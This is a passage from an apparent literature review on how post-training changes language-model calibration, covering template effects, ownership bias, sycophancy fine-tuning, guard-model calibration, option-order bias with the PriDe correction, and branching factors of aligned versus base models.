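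The template appears to matter more when models write free text. Huang, Li and colleagues counted the wrong answers that models gave with a confidence of at least 0.95. The base Mistral 7B gave 63, and the aligned version gave 864 without the template and 1,630 with it. In the same order, the counts were 18, 108 and 637 for Llama 3 8B, and 92, 378 and 924 for Qwen3 8B.

They conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the increase, but their counts don't support this. The aligned weights without the template produce 51 per cent of the increase for Mistral, 34 per cent for Qwen3 and 15 per cent for Llama. The counts also call for some caution, because the paper's main comparison gives 1,768 such errors for the aligned Qwen3 8B.

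The two studies are easier to reconcile given what the template can change in each. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues supply "Answer:" and read a letter, so the template can do little to affect the form of the reply. In free text, the template can change the wording of the whole answer, and therefore the geometric mean.

### The same answer from the user or the model

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether making an answer appear to be a model's own increases the model's confidence in it. They showed each aligned model a question with a proposed answer, either in the model's turn of the conversation or in the user's message, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. They did this for all four options of each MMLU question, so most of the answers presented as the model's own came from the researchers.

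They measured confidence by three methods. The first was P(True), the probability of the word "true" when the model judges the answer. The second was a percentage, and the third was a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers between 0 and 1. These are the average ECE values over the six models:

| Method | Base model | Aligned, answer in model's turn | Aligned, answer in user's message |
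|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

Average confidence was higher for answers in the model's own turn, by 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with phrases. Some individual differences were tiny, such as 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B with percentages. GPT-5.2, the one closed model in the study, showed the same pattern, with differences of 7.6 to 22.2 points. The pattern also held on average for school mathematics, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options.

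The researchers call this an ownership bias. They suggest that the model trusts its own answer on the assumption that it would otherwise have given a different one. They contrast this with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which should have raised confidence in the user's answers. That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the user only listed the answer and did not claim to believe it. The prompts also differed slightly, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the effect may not come entirely from the answer's position in the conversation.

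Copying the model's answer into a new user message and asking how likely it is to be correct therefore improves calibration, without retraining or access to the weights. When confidence is expressed in phrases, average ECE falls below that of the base models. When it is measured with P(True), about half of the gap closes.

These ECE values cover all four options, only one of which is right, so they are a poor measure of calibration on the answers a model would choose. A model that was 100 per cent confident in every option would have an ECE of 0.75, and almost anything that lowered its confidence in all of them would look like an improvement. The aligned models were not far from this. Their confidences in a question's four options should add up to 100 per cent, but with the answers in the model's turn the average total was about 198 to 315 per cent, depending on the method. With the answers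 in the user's message, it was 135 to 243 per cent.

The Brier score is a stricter test of the remedy. Assigning every option 25 per cent confidence would score 0.1875. With the answer in the user's message, the aligned models averaged 0.208 with P(True), 0.352 with percentages and 0.181 with phrases, so only the phrases did better than this uninformative guess, and only slightly. The remedy removes a good deal of excess confidence, but these results do not show that the remaining confidence would help a user decide which answers to trust.

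### Which training step does the harm

Comparing released models cannot show which post-training step worsens calibration, because each step uses different data. *Know When You're Wrong* avoids this problem by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same classification, mathematics and trivia data. SFT on the correct answers produced well-calibrated confidence, while GRPO and DPO both made calibration worse.

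The DPO pairs were unusual, however. For the classification tasks, the rejected response was a randomly chosen wrong label, but for mathematics and trivia it was an empty string. The model was therefore trained on mathematics and trivia to prefer the correct answer to an empty response, with no wrong answers to reject.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that models trained with SFT were much better calibrated than those trained with GRPO, even on tasks unlike the training data, although GRPO improved accuracy more. To look for the cause, the researchers examined the model before either kind of training. They sampled 64 outputs for each question and measured the probability of the token that stated the final decision. That probability was very close to 1 in almost all the outputs, whether the decision was right or wrong.

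GRPO can only reinforce outputs that the model already produces, so it had almost no well-calibrated decisions to reward. Most of the model's overconfidence at this token was there from the start. The token's probability is also probably a limited measure of confidence in the answer, because once a model has written out reasoning that leads to B, the next letter is very likely to be B, however shaky the reasoning was.

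The good results for SFT seem to conflict with the multilingual study, in which SFT alone caused overconfidence. He et al. had found that SFT raised confidence in AlpacaFarm's model but left Zephyr's unchanged. The content of the training data may explain the difference. If SFT uses correct answers to questions like those in the test, the loss rewards accurate probabilities, much as it does in text prediction. Ordinary chat data contains few exam answers, so training on it raises confidence in general without teaching the model how often its answer letters are right.

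The findings more consistently suggest that preference training harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that Zephyr became significantly miscalibrated at the DPO stage, and He and colleagues had found the same. Huang, Li and colleagues followed a version of Llama 3.1 8B through SFT, DPO and RLVR. In their account, SFT first concentrates probability on fewer tokens, and preference training then widens the gaps between logits until many wrong answers have probabilities above 0.95.

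They tested the role of those gaps by training Mistral 7B with a version of DPO that set a limit, based on the model's uncertainty, on how far the gap between two responses could grow. Over several passes through the data, this produced up to 35.3 per cent fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO. Unlimited gaps therefore cause some of the errors, but about two thirds remained even with the largest reduction.

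### Training a model to agree with the user

Very little of the calibration evidence concerns safety training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense name sycophancy as one way RLHF could harm calibration, because a sycophantic model adjusts its confidence to the user's beliefs.

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to produce this effect on purpose by using GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 3,000 trivia questions in which the user claimed to believe a wrong answer. A reply scored 1 for agreeing with the user, −1 for contradicting them and 0.2 otherwise, plus up to 0.5 for words such as "definitely". Sahoo also trained a control model with SFT on the same questions and their correct answers.

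He then read the option-letter probabilities on 1,000 MMLU questions. ECE was 0.097 for the starting model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the sycophancy-trained model. The sycophancy-trained model's increase of 0.006 over the starting model was not significant (p = 0.38). Despite the paper's title, the experiment found no clear harm to calibration.

The experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Sahoo estimates that detecting a difference of this size would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The training was short, and the starting model corrected the planted answer in two of three trial prompts. The MMLU questions also contained no user opinion, so a model that had learned to agree with users would have had no chance to do so.

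The controls have problems too. The paper describes the starting model as raw pretrained weights but elsewhere calls it instruction-tuned, so post-training had probably already affected its calibration. The control model was trained with SFT and the sycophantic one with GRPO, so even a significant difference between them could have come from the algorithm. A GRPO run that rewarded correct answers would have been a better comparison.

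### Refusals and guard models

No published study appears to isolate how refusal training affects the calibration of a model's answers. Among the closest, *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on refusals only, on mixed data and with DPO, but it reports how often they refuse harmful and harmless requests, not their calibration. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tests models' confidence about whether they will refuse, rather than whether their answers are right. The four frontier models it tested predicted their own refusals well in clear cases and much less well near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

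*The Alignment Veto* (2025) tests the 32-billion-parameter OLMo on questions of cultural knowledge at successive stages of its training. On sensitive questions, the model refused more often with each stage, but the answers it still gave did not become less accurate. This fits the idea that refusal training mostly adds refusal as a possible reply and leaves the model's knowledge intact.

If so, refusals would lower the probability of all the option letters alike, and measured confidence would fall only where researchers do not rescale the letters' probabilities. Refusal training could also change the letters' probabilities relative to each other, but nobody seems to have measured this.

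More is known about guard models, language models fine-tuned to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 datasets, rescaling the probabilities of the two labels to sum to one. Average ECE ranged from 14.4 to 28.5 per cent for prompts and from 11.4 to 28.0 per cent for replies. Several models gave most of their labels a confidence above 90 per cent.

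Calibration also varied between datasets. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0 per cent on one set of prompts and 68.1 per cent on another. A guard with a fixed confidence threshold could therefore behave very differently when the prompts it receives change.

Liu and colleagues also tested prompts written to get around safety training. On these, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9 per cent, even though its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 92.8 per cent. An F1 that high implies that at least 86 per cent of the labels were right, so overconfidence can explain at most 14 points of the ECE. Unless the paper defines confidence differently, the rest must be underconfidence, which would mean that guard models can err in both directions.

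These results come from models trained to classify harm, so they don't show what happens when a general assistant learns to refuse. They also compare the guards only with one another, not with the models they were built from, so it's unclear how much of the error the safety training added.

### What this means for the three views

Tuning must have changed how models ranked at least some of the answer options. It raised accuracy on MMLU in all six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, by 3.7 percentage points on average, and sharpening the probabilities cannot change accuracy because it preserves the options' ranking. The MMLU-Pro results look more like sharpening, since confidence roughly doubled in Gemma 3 12B while accuracy hardly changed.

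The ownership bias is also hard to explain by sharpening alone. The token probability P(True) was 16 points higher when the same answer appeared in the model's own turn. Sharpening multiplies the log odds by a constant, which gives no reason for P(True) to depend on who gave the answer. The bias is closer to what the second view predicts, that post-training raises some probabilities for reasons unrelated to correctness.

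Researchers reading the wrong token would explain more of the calibration error in free text than in multiple-choice tests. This explanation is consistent with the template's large effect on confident errors and with the near-certain probabilities that models give option letters after written reasoning. It does not explain why the average ECE for option letters more than tripled when the aligned models received the same plain prompt as their base models.

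The evidence therefore favours a mixture of the first two views for option letters. Sharpening could account for most of the rise in confidence, and changed preferences for the rest. Most of these studies report only totals for each model, so they cannot show how much each contributes. Separating the two requires comparing the choices of base and aligned models on the same questions, including with the options reordered.

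## How much of the probability depends on the order and labels of the options

Moving an option up the list or giving it a different letter changes the probability a model assigns to it, even though its content stays the same. Position bias is a tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list, and label bias is a tendency to favour it because of its letter. Researchers often call the two together selection bias.

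The order of the options can matter because the network computes each token's representation from its position in the prompt and the tokens before it. Reordering the options therefore changes the attention scores and can change the probabilities, as Guda, Francis and colleagues explain in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025).

### Telling position from label

A simple model helps to show what each experiment can detect. Let the logit for an option with content $x$, in position $i$ and with letter $d$, be

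$$z = c(x) + a_i + b_d$$

where $c$ is the effect of the content, $a$ of the position and $b$ of the letter. Real models need not add these effects so neatly.

The most common experiment shuffles the contents of the options and leaves the letters in alphabetical order. A is then always first, so the experiment can measure only the sum $a_1 + b_A$. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, ran it on 899 questions about teaching, swapping the right answer into each of the four places in turn. Some models tended to avoid D, but the researchers say they can't tell whether the cause was the letter or the last place in the list.

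Swapping the letters separates label bias from position bias. If the list runs C, A, D, B from top to bottom and the model still favours A, it has a label bias. If it now favours C, it has a position bias.

Removing the letters eliminates $b$, but researchers then have to score the text of each option instead of its letter, so different wordings again compete for probability.

### Early results on reordering

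In 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options changed models' performance by 13 to 75 per cent. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) later described these figures as losses, while *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) described a gain of up to 75 per cent for GPT-4. A gap between the best and worst orders would fit both descriptions.

Such a gap can be large even if reordering has no effect on average accuracy. Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of questions right in every order, 20 per cent wrong in every order, and the remaining 40 per cent right in half of the possible orders. Its average accuracy under random ordering is 60 per cent. Someone who knew the answers and picked an order for each question could make the accuracy anything from 40 to 80 per cent.

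Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) then traced most of the bias to the letters in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They measured it with the standard deviation of recalls (RStd):

$$\mathrm{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar r)^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the model's recall for letter $i$, which is the share of questions it gets right when the right answer is at that letter, and $\bar r$ is the average recall over the $n$ letters. Recalls of 80, 70, 60 and 50 per cent give an RStd of 11.2 percentage points.

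Didenko and colleagues report that moving the letters to different positions hardly changed this measure, but removing them lowered it considerably. On MMLU, the measure fell from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B-Instruct. Label bias can therefore explain most of the imbalance in GPT-3.5, but nearly half of Falcon's remained without the letters. Removing the letters also lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA.

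The preferred letter varied between models. On 1,000 questions whose right answers were spread evenly over the letters, the models chose:

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 34.6% | 27.3% | 22.3% | 15.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 22.5% | 25.6% | 32.3% | 19.6% |

Jeong and colleagues tested Claude 3 Haiku, an aligned model from Anthropic, with the option letters removed and, separately, with the option order randomized. They measured how far its choices on MMLU were from an even split over the four options, using a divergence that is zero for an even split. The divergence fell from 0.0191 to 0.0101 without letters and to 0.0033 with random order. The larger fall with random order is puzzling, because a model with a fixed preference for one letter or position should keep it when the options are shuffled.

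Removing the option labels or shuffling the options lowered accuracy by at most three points, but doing both lowered it from 67.6 to 23.8 per cent, about chance. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the model could no longer rely on shortcuts. However, accuracy would also be near chance if the scoring matched the unlabelled, shuffled replies to the wrong original options, so this result is weak evidence about what the model knows.

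In another experiment, which is easier to interpret, they put the right answers only in the positions that Haiku tended to avoid, and its accuracy fell from 67.0 to 53.3 per cent.

Removing the option letters does not always weaken a model's preference for a position. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had models write multiple-choice questions instead of answering them, and the models put the right answer first more often when the options had no letters. This doesn't contradict Zheng and colleagues, because writing a question is a different task from answering one.

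### Separating the letter from the answer

PriDe, the correction method that Zheng and colleagues proposed, treats the observed probability of a letter as the product of two terms. If letter $d$ holds content $x$ in a particular order, then

$$P_{\text{observed}}(d) = \frac{P_{\text{prior}}(d)\;P_{\text{content}}(x)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The prior is the model's preference for the letter whatever it holds, and the content term is the preference for the answer itself.

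PriDe first estimates the prior on a small sample of questions, about 5 per cent of the data according to Jeong and colleagues. It presents each sampled question in several orders so that every letter holds every answer once. Four cyclic shifts are enough for four options. It then averages the logarithm of each letter's probability over the orders. Since every letter has held the same answers, the content terms add the same amount to every average and disappear when the results are rescaled to sum to one, which leaves the prior for that question.

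PriDe averages the priors over the sample to get one prior for the whole test. It then runs the model once on each remaining question, divides each letter's probability by the prior and rescales the results. With 5 per cent of the questions in the sample and four orders for each, this takes an average of 1.15 passes per question, compared with 4 for reordering every question.

Suppose there are two options. The model gives A a probability of 0.80 when A holds answer X, and 0.70 when A holds answer Y. The odds of A against B are 4 in the first order and 2.33 in the second. Under the PriDe model, the label odds are the square root of their product and the content odds are the square root of their ratio:

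$$\text{A against B} = \sqrt{4 \times 2.33} \approx 3.06, \qquad \text{X against Y} = \sqrt{4 / 2.33} \approx 1.31$$

The prior for A is therefore 0.75, and the content term for X is 0.57. Plain averaging gives a similar result, 0.55, because X has a probability of 0.80 in the first order and 0.30 in the second. In log odds, the original 0.80 is 1.39, of which 1.12 comes from the letter and 0.27 from the answer's content.

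The correction can also change the chosen answer. If the model gives A a probability of 0.90 on a new question, dividing by the prior lowers it to 0.75. A probability of 0.60 falls to 0.33, and B becomes the answer.

In this example A is always first, so the estimated "label prior" includes any preference for the first position. This isn't a problem as long as the letters stay in the same order throughout the test.

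### When one prior does not fit every question

Guda and colleagues compared PriDe with other corrections on three models of about 3 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They argue that measures such as RStd use only one order of the options and so don't capture how much reordering them changes the answers. An older alternative, the fluctuation rate, is the share of questions on which reversing the options changes the chosen answer. It doesn't count changes in probability that leave the choice the same.

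Their own measure, the permutation bias metric (PBM), needs no answer key. It takes the variance of each answer's probability over all orders $\pi$ and averages it over the $n$ answers:

$$\mathrm{PBM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}\bigl(P(x_i \mid \pi)\bigr)$$

In the two-option example, X has probabilities of 0.80 and 0.30, so its variance is 0.0625. Y has the same variance, and PBM is 0.0625.

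On average, PriDe improved accuracy more than the other corrections and lowered RStd by 24 per cent, but it nearly tripled PBM. With Phi-2 on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy stayed at about 55 per cent while PBM rose from 0.027 to 0.151.

One possible explanation is that the strength of the bias varies between questions. Suppose a model gives X a probability of 0.90 wherever it appears. Dividing by the prior from the earlier example introduces an order effect, lowering X to 0.75 when it is at A and raising it to 0.96 when it is at B.

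Averaging the probabilities over every order avoids this problem, because it assumes nothing about how the bias works. It reduces PBM to zero by construction, so a PBM of zero doesn't show that the averaged probabilities are accurate. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. In the exception, Phi-2 on ARC Challenge, it fell from 55.2 to 45.5 per cent.

Four options have 24 possible orders, so averaging over all of them takes a lot of compute. Guda and colleagues reduce this by processing the question once and reusing the result for every order. This works because each token's representation depends only on the text before it, and the options come after the question.

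They also trained a small LoRA add-on to make the probabilities more consistent, so that a single pass would be enough. The add-on lowered PBM by 58 per cent on average and reduced it on tests outside the training data. But the training loss includes a penalty on entropy, to stop the model from giving every option the same probability. That penalty favours confident answers whether or not they are right, so the method could make overconfidence worse, but the researchers did not measure calibration.

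### Which models still show the bias

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested aligned models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The researchers placed the right answer to every MMLU question at A, then B, then C, then D, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest of the four accuracies. The letters stayed in order, so the gap combines label bias and position bias.

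These are the gaps in percentage points. The last column is the largest gap in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese or Spanish when the prompt asked the model to think step by step:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Largest gap outside English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 27.5 |
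| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

When models answer directly, bias falls only weakly with size, although Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 has a larger gap than the 8-billion version, and DeepSeek V4 has a larger one than its smaller predecessor. V4's gaps of around 8 points are too big to ignore when interpreting its probabilities.

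Step-by-step reasoning had a clearer effect, reducing the average gap in English from 8.0 to 3.5 points. It worked less well in other languages. In Chinese, for example, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points. The non-English samples contain 1,425 questions for each position of the right answer, so chance could produce a gap of about 2 points but not one of 20.

The worked examples can create bias. The five examples raised Qwen3 1.7B's gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points, and DeepSeek V3.2's from 1.6 to 10.1. Calibration studies often use five examples to show base models the answer format, so this bias could affect their results.

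Li and colleagues describe models that write long reasoning before answering as nearly immune to position bias. They tested two such models on these questions, DeepSeek V3.2 and V4, and V4 had little bias to remove. Even if the finding holds more widely, it concerns written answers, not the probabilities of the option letters.

### Questions with two options

Order also has more influence when the model has less basis for choosing between the options. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, tested this with 7,609 questions in Italian. In the easiest version, the model saw a passage containing the answer and chose between that answer and a plausible wrong one. The second version removed the passage. The third offered two irrelevant answers, one of which the researchers arbitrarily designated as correct.

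They asked every question in both orders. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the designated answer when it came first:

| Model | With passage | Without passage | Two irrelevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.4 | +37.4 | +54.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.1 | +3.3 | −17.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2.1 | +15.3 | +35.4 |
| Gemini 2 | +1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | +1.1 | −12.4 | +41.7 |

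Labruna and colleagues say that the bias grows exponentially with uncertainty, but three levels of difficulty are too few to show that the growth is exponential. Many replies were also unusable, including 2,026 of Llama's in one condition. Still, the effect of order was larger in the third version than in the first for every model.

The researchers suggest that models rely on position when the content does little to favour one answer. But a constant bias could also make the effect of position larger in these cases, without any change in how the model decides. Suppose there are two options, and an answer's log odds rise by 1 when it comes first and fall by 1 when it comes second. If the content alone gives an answer log odds of 4, its probability is 0.99 when it comes first and 0.95 when it comes second. If the content favours neither answer, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27.

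The direction of the preference changes, however, which a constant bias would not explain. Phi-4 favoured the second answer when the passage was missing and the first when both answers were irrelevant. The direction also varied with the type of task. When choosing the better of two written answers to a question, four of the five models leaned towards the first, but when choosing the more persuasive of two replies from an online debate, all five leaned towards the second. Phi-4 picked the more persuasive reply in 82.0 per cent of cases when it came second and 17.8 per cent when it came first.

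This is a serious problem for PriDe because it uses a single prior, and a prior estimated on one kind of question could shift the probabilities in the wrong direction on another.

### Whether post-training causes the bias

At least some of the bias comes from training on text prediction, because LLaMA-30B, a base model, chose A more than twice as often as D on the balanced questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an aligned model, preferred C, but it comes from a different developer, so comparing the two doesn't show what post-training changed.

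Neither study can measure that change, because Li and colleagues had no base models and Guda and colleagues tested only one version of each model.

Sharpening a base model's probabilities can raise PBM without changing which options the model chooses. If post-training multiplies all the log odds by 2.5, the model that gives X 0.80 in one order and 0.30 in the other will give it 0.97 and 0.11. PBM roughly triples, from 0.0625 to 0.186, but the model still chooses A in both orders. Pure sharpening could therefore explain a higher PBM after post-training, but not a higher fluctuation rate.

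*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for question wording instead of option order. It tested Llama 2 7B and its chat version on 1,000 questions from each of two factual question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model gave 12 replies to each question, either all from one wording or spread over several paraphrases. The study treated a model as less certain the more its replies differed in meaning.

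They call their measure calibration, but it is AUROC, which measures discrimination:

| Replies sampled from | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, 12 replies | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Six wordings, 2 replies each | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing hardly helped the base model, but it helped the chat model enough to close about half of the gap between them. Changing the wording therefore revealed uncertainty that the chat model's replies to a single wording did not show.

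Cox and colleagues also calculated how much of the total variation in replies came from differences between wordings. With two wordings and six replies to each, this share on TriviaQA was 38.0 per cent for the chat model and 34.0 per cent for the base model. On Natural Questions, it was 32.1 per cent for the chat model and 25.5 per cent for the base model. With six wordings, the two models differed by only about one percentage point. The researchers conclude that post-training may make a model overfit to particular wordings.

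Sharpening could produce the same result without making the model sensitive to anything new. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.80 under one wording and 0.30 under another. Differences between wordings then account for 25 per cent of the variation in sampled replies. Sharpening that multiplies the log odds by 2.5 raises this share to 75 per cent, because it moves the two probabilities further apart and makes replies to the same wording vary less.

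The lower AUROC may have a similar cause. If a sharpened model gives the same reply 12 times on many questions, the replies no longer show which of those questions it is less sure about. The paraphrase study shows that an aligned model's confidence depends more on incidental features of the prompt, but not whether post-training created that dependence or magnified one the base model already had.

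### What the bias does to confidence

A bias towards one letter can worsen calibration without changing any of the model's answers. Suppose every question has two options, and the model would give its preferred answer a probability of 0.80 based on content alone. That answer is right 80 per cent of the time and appears equally often at A and B. If the bias adds 1 to the log odds of A, the preferred answer has a probability of 0.92 at A and 0.60 at B. It is still the more probable option in both positions, so accuracy stays at 80 per cent, but ECE rises from zero to 0.16.

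No single temperature can correct this, because the model is overconfident at A and underconfident at B. Averaging over both orders gives 0.76, which is close to the true 0.80.

On harder questions, the same bias produces overconfidence overall. Suppose that, based on content alone, the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.60, and that answer is right 60 per cent of the time. When the answer is at A, the bias raises its probability to 0.80. When it is at B, the bias makes the model choose the other answer with a confidence of 0.64, and that answer is right 40 per cent of the time. Averaged over the two orders, confidence is 0.72 and accuracy is 0.50. Label bias can therefore cause part of the overconfidence that researchers measure in aligned models, mainly on questions where the content does not strongly favour any option.

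A model's accuracy can be a poor measure of how much its probabilities depend on option order. On medical exam questions, Guda and colleagues found that averaging over the orders raised accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points. Yet the square root of PBM, the typical amount by which an option's probability varied between orders, was 0.24 for Qwen2.5 3B, 0.29 for Phi-2 and 0.13 for Llama 3.2 3B. For Qwen2.5 3B and Phi-2, an option's probability in one order is a poor predictor of its probability in another. Lelièvre and colleagues likewise found that accuracy in the original order was very close to the average over the four placements, even for models that avoided D.

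One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the question with the options in several orders, translate each chosen letter back into its answer and count how often the model chooses the same answer. In the simple additive model with two options, the same answer is chosen in both orders only if its content outweighs the bias. The language model in the PriDe example chooses A both times, so its answer switches from X to Y. The method needs only written replies, so it also works for commercial models whose developers don't release token probabilities.

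Some evidence suggests that varying the order is more useful than repeating the same prompt. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 and ChatGPT acted as judges. Replacing some of the repeats with swapped orders, with no extra computation, raised agreement slightly, from 60.9 to 62.5 per cent for GPT-4 and from 55.6 to 58.7 per cent for ChatGPT.

Disagreement between orders may also help to identify difficult questions, though there is less evidence for this. Guda and colleagues suggest that PBM could measure a test's difficulty without an answer key, because all three of their models had the highest PBM on the medical questions. But Phi-2's PBM was less than half as high on a set of telecommunications questions, even though it was less accurate on them (25.7 per cent, compared with 35.9 per cent on the medical questions).

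Comparing a model's answers across option orders doesn't reveal an error that the model makes in every order. If the model gives a common misconception a probability of 0.95 wherever the option appears, averaging over the orders leaves it at 0.95. Averaging removes the overconfidence that comes from letters and positions, but correcting the rest requires comparing the model's probabilities with known answers.

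## How far post-training narrows the range of outputs

An option letter is a single token, but most replies run to dozens or hundreds of tokens, and small changes in each token's probability compound over that length. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.90 at every step, a 20-token reply made up entirely of most likely tokens has a probability of 0.12. At 0.98 per step, that probability is 0.67. Fairly modest changes at each token can therefore lead a model to give almost the same reply, word for word, each time it answers a prompt.

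Aligned models produce less varied outputs than base models. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) reports a mean token entropy of 1.48 for a base model and 0.96 for its aligned version. In *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), Yang, Li and Holtzman convert such entropies into an effective number of choices per token, which they call the branching factor.

### The branching factor

Writing a reply is like moving down a tree in which each token is a choice of branch. If every step offers $B$ equally likely branches, there are $B^N$ possible replies of $N$ tokens, and their entropy is $N \ln B$. Real models don't branch so evenly, so the definition works backwards from the entropy:

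$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $Y_{1:N}$ is the reply. The entropy uses natural logarithms, so it is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A factor of 1 means only one reply is possible. Over 20 tokens, a factor of 3 corresponds to about 3.5 billion equally likely replies, and a factor of 1.5 to about 3,300.

There are too many possible replies to list, so Yang and colleagues sample 50 for each prompt. They average the entropy over the tokens of each reply, then across the 50 replies, and take the exponential of the result.

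Calculating the entropy at every step of a long reply takes a lot of memory, so the researchers instead use the negative logarithm of the reply's probability, divided by its length. This works because the entropy at each step is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens the model might pick. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The entropy is 0.325 nats, while $-\ln p$ is 0.105 for the likely token and 2.303 for the unlikely one. A single token therefore gives a poor estimate, with a typical error of 0.66 nats.

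These errors tend to cancel over many tokens. Whatever the model has written so far, the expected error at the next step is zero, so errors at different steps are uncorrelated and the variance of their average over $N$ tokens shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. After 100 such tokens, the average is typically off by 0.07 nats. This result applies to the text of one reply. Other replies may lead into more or less predictable text, so the method still needs many samples.

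Even 50 samples can miss rare replies with high entropy. In one test, the estimated entropy kept rising as the number of samples grew from 4 to 64. The researchers therefore treat their branching factors as lower bounds and trust the ratio between a base model and its aligned version more than either model's branching factor.

The sampling method could also affect that ratio. It used a temperature of 1 but kept only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Suppose a base model spreads its probability evenly over 12 tokens, while the aligned model gives one token 0.92 and eight others 0.01 each. Before truncation, the factors are 12 and 1.56, a ratio of 7.7. Truncation removes the aligned model's eight alternatives, which makes it look completely certain, and the factors become 11 and 1, a ratio of 11.

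### Base and aligned models compared

Yang and colleagues compared base and aligned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on five tasks. The models answered MMLU questions, wrote about a topic while avoiding banned words, wrote news articles, continued stories, and continued strings of random tokens.

The base models' branching factor was usually two to five times the aligned models'. At the start of a reply, it could be 12 for a base model and 1.2 for its aligned version, a fall from about 2.5 to 0.2 nats. Averaged over whole replies, the largest ratio was about 10, on the random strings. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did. In separate tests, the OLMo 2 models' outputs narrowed less.

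The gap nearly disappears under some conditions. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, with step-by-step reasoning and a temperature of 0.6, the branching factors were almost equal. The table also shows how accuracy changed when the researchers raised the temperature to 1 and stopped truncating:

| Model | Branching factor | Accuracy, T = 0.6, truncated | Accuracy, T = 1, not truncated |
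|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 1.31 | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, aligned | 1.28 | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.35 | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, aligned | 1.31 | 63.0% | 50.5% |

The base models lost more accuracy, which suggests that some of their extra range consists of tokens that lead to reasoning errors. A model can produce a wide range of outputs without having well-calibrated probabilities over the possible answers.

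It is unclear which training stage narrows outputs most. For story writing, SFT lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT lowered it by 14.9 per cent and DPO by 25.6 per cent. In another model family, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT, and to 2.17 after either DPO or PPO.

These are mostly older open models, and the size of the effect in current commercial models is unknown. Raw branching factors cannot be compared across model families because each family splits text into tokens differently.

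### Narrowing as a reply proceeds

The branching factor usually falls as a reply gets longer, in both base and aligned models. A model that writes longer replies could therefore have a lower average branching factor even if post-training had not changed its probabilities at any position.

Yang and colleagues added an experiment during peer review to separate the two effects. They replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's reply with random tokens and let the model continue. In both base and aligned models, the branching factor jumped and then generally fell. It stayed lower in the aligned models and fell faster. In one aligned model, Qwen3 4B, the branching factor was so close to 1 that noise obscured the pattern.

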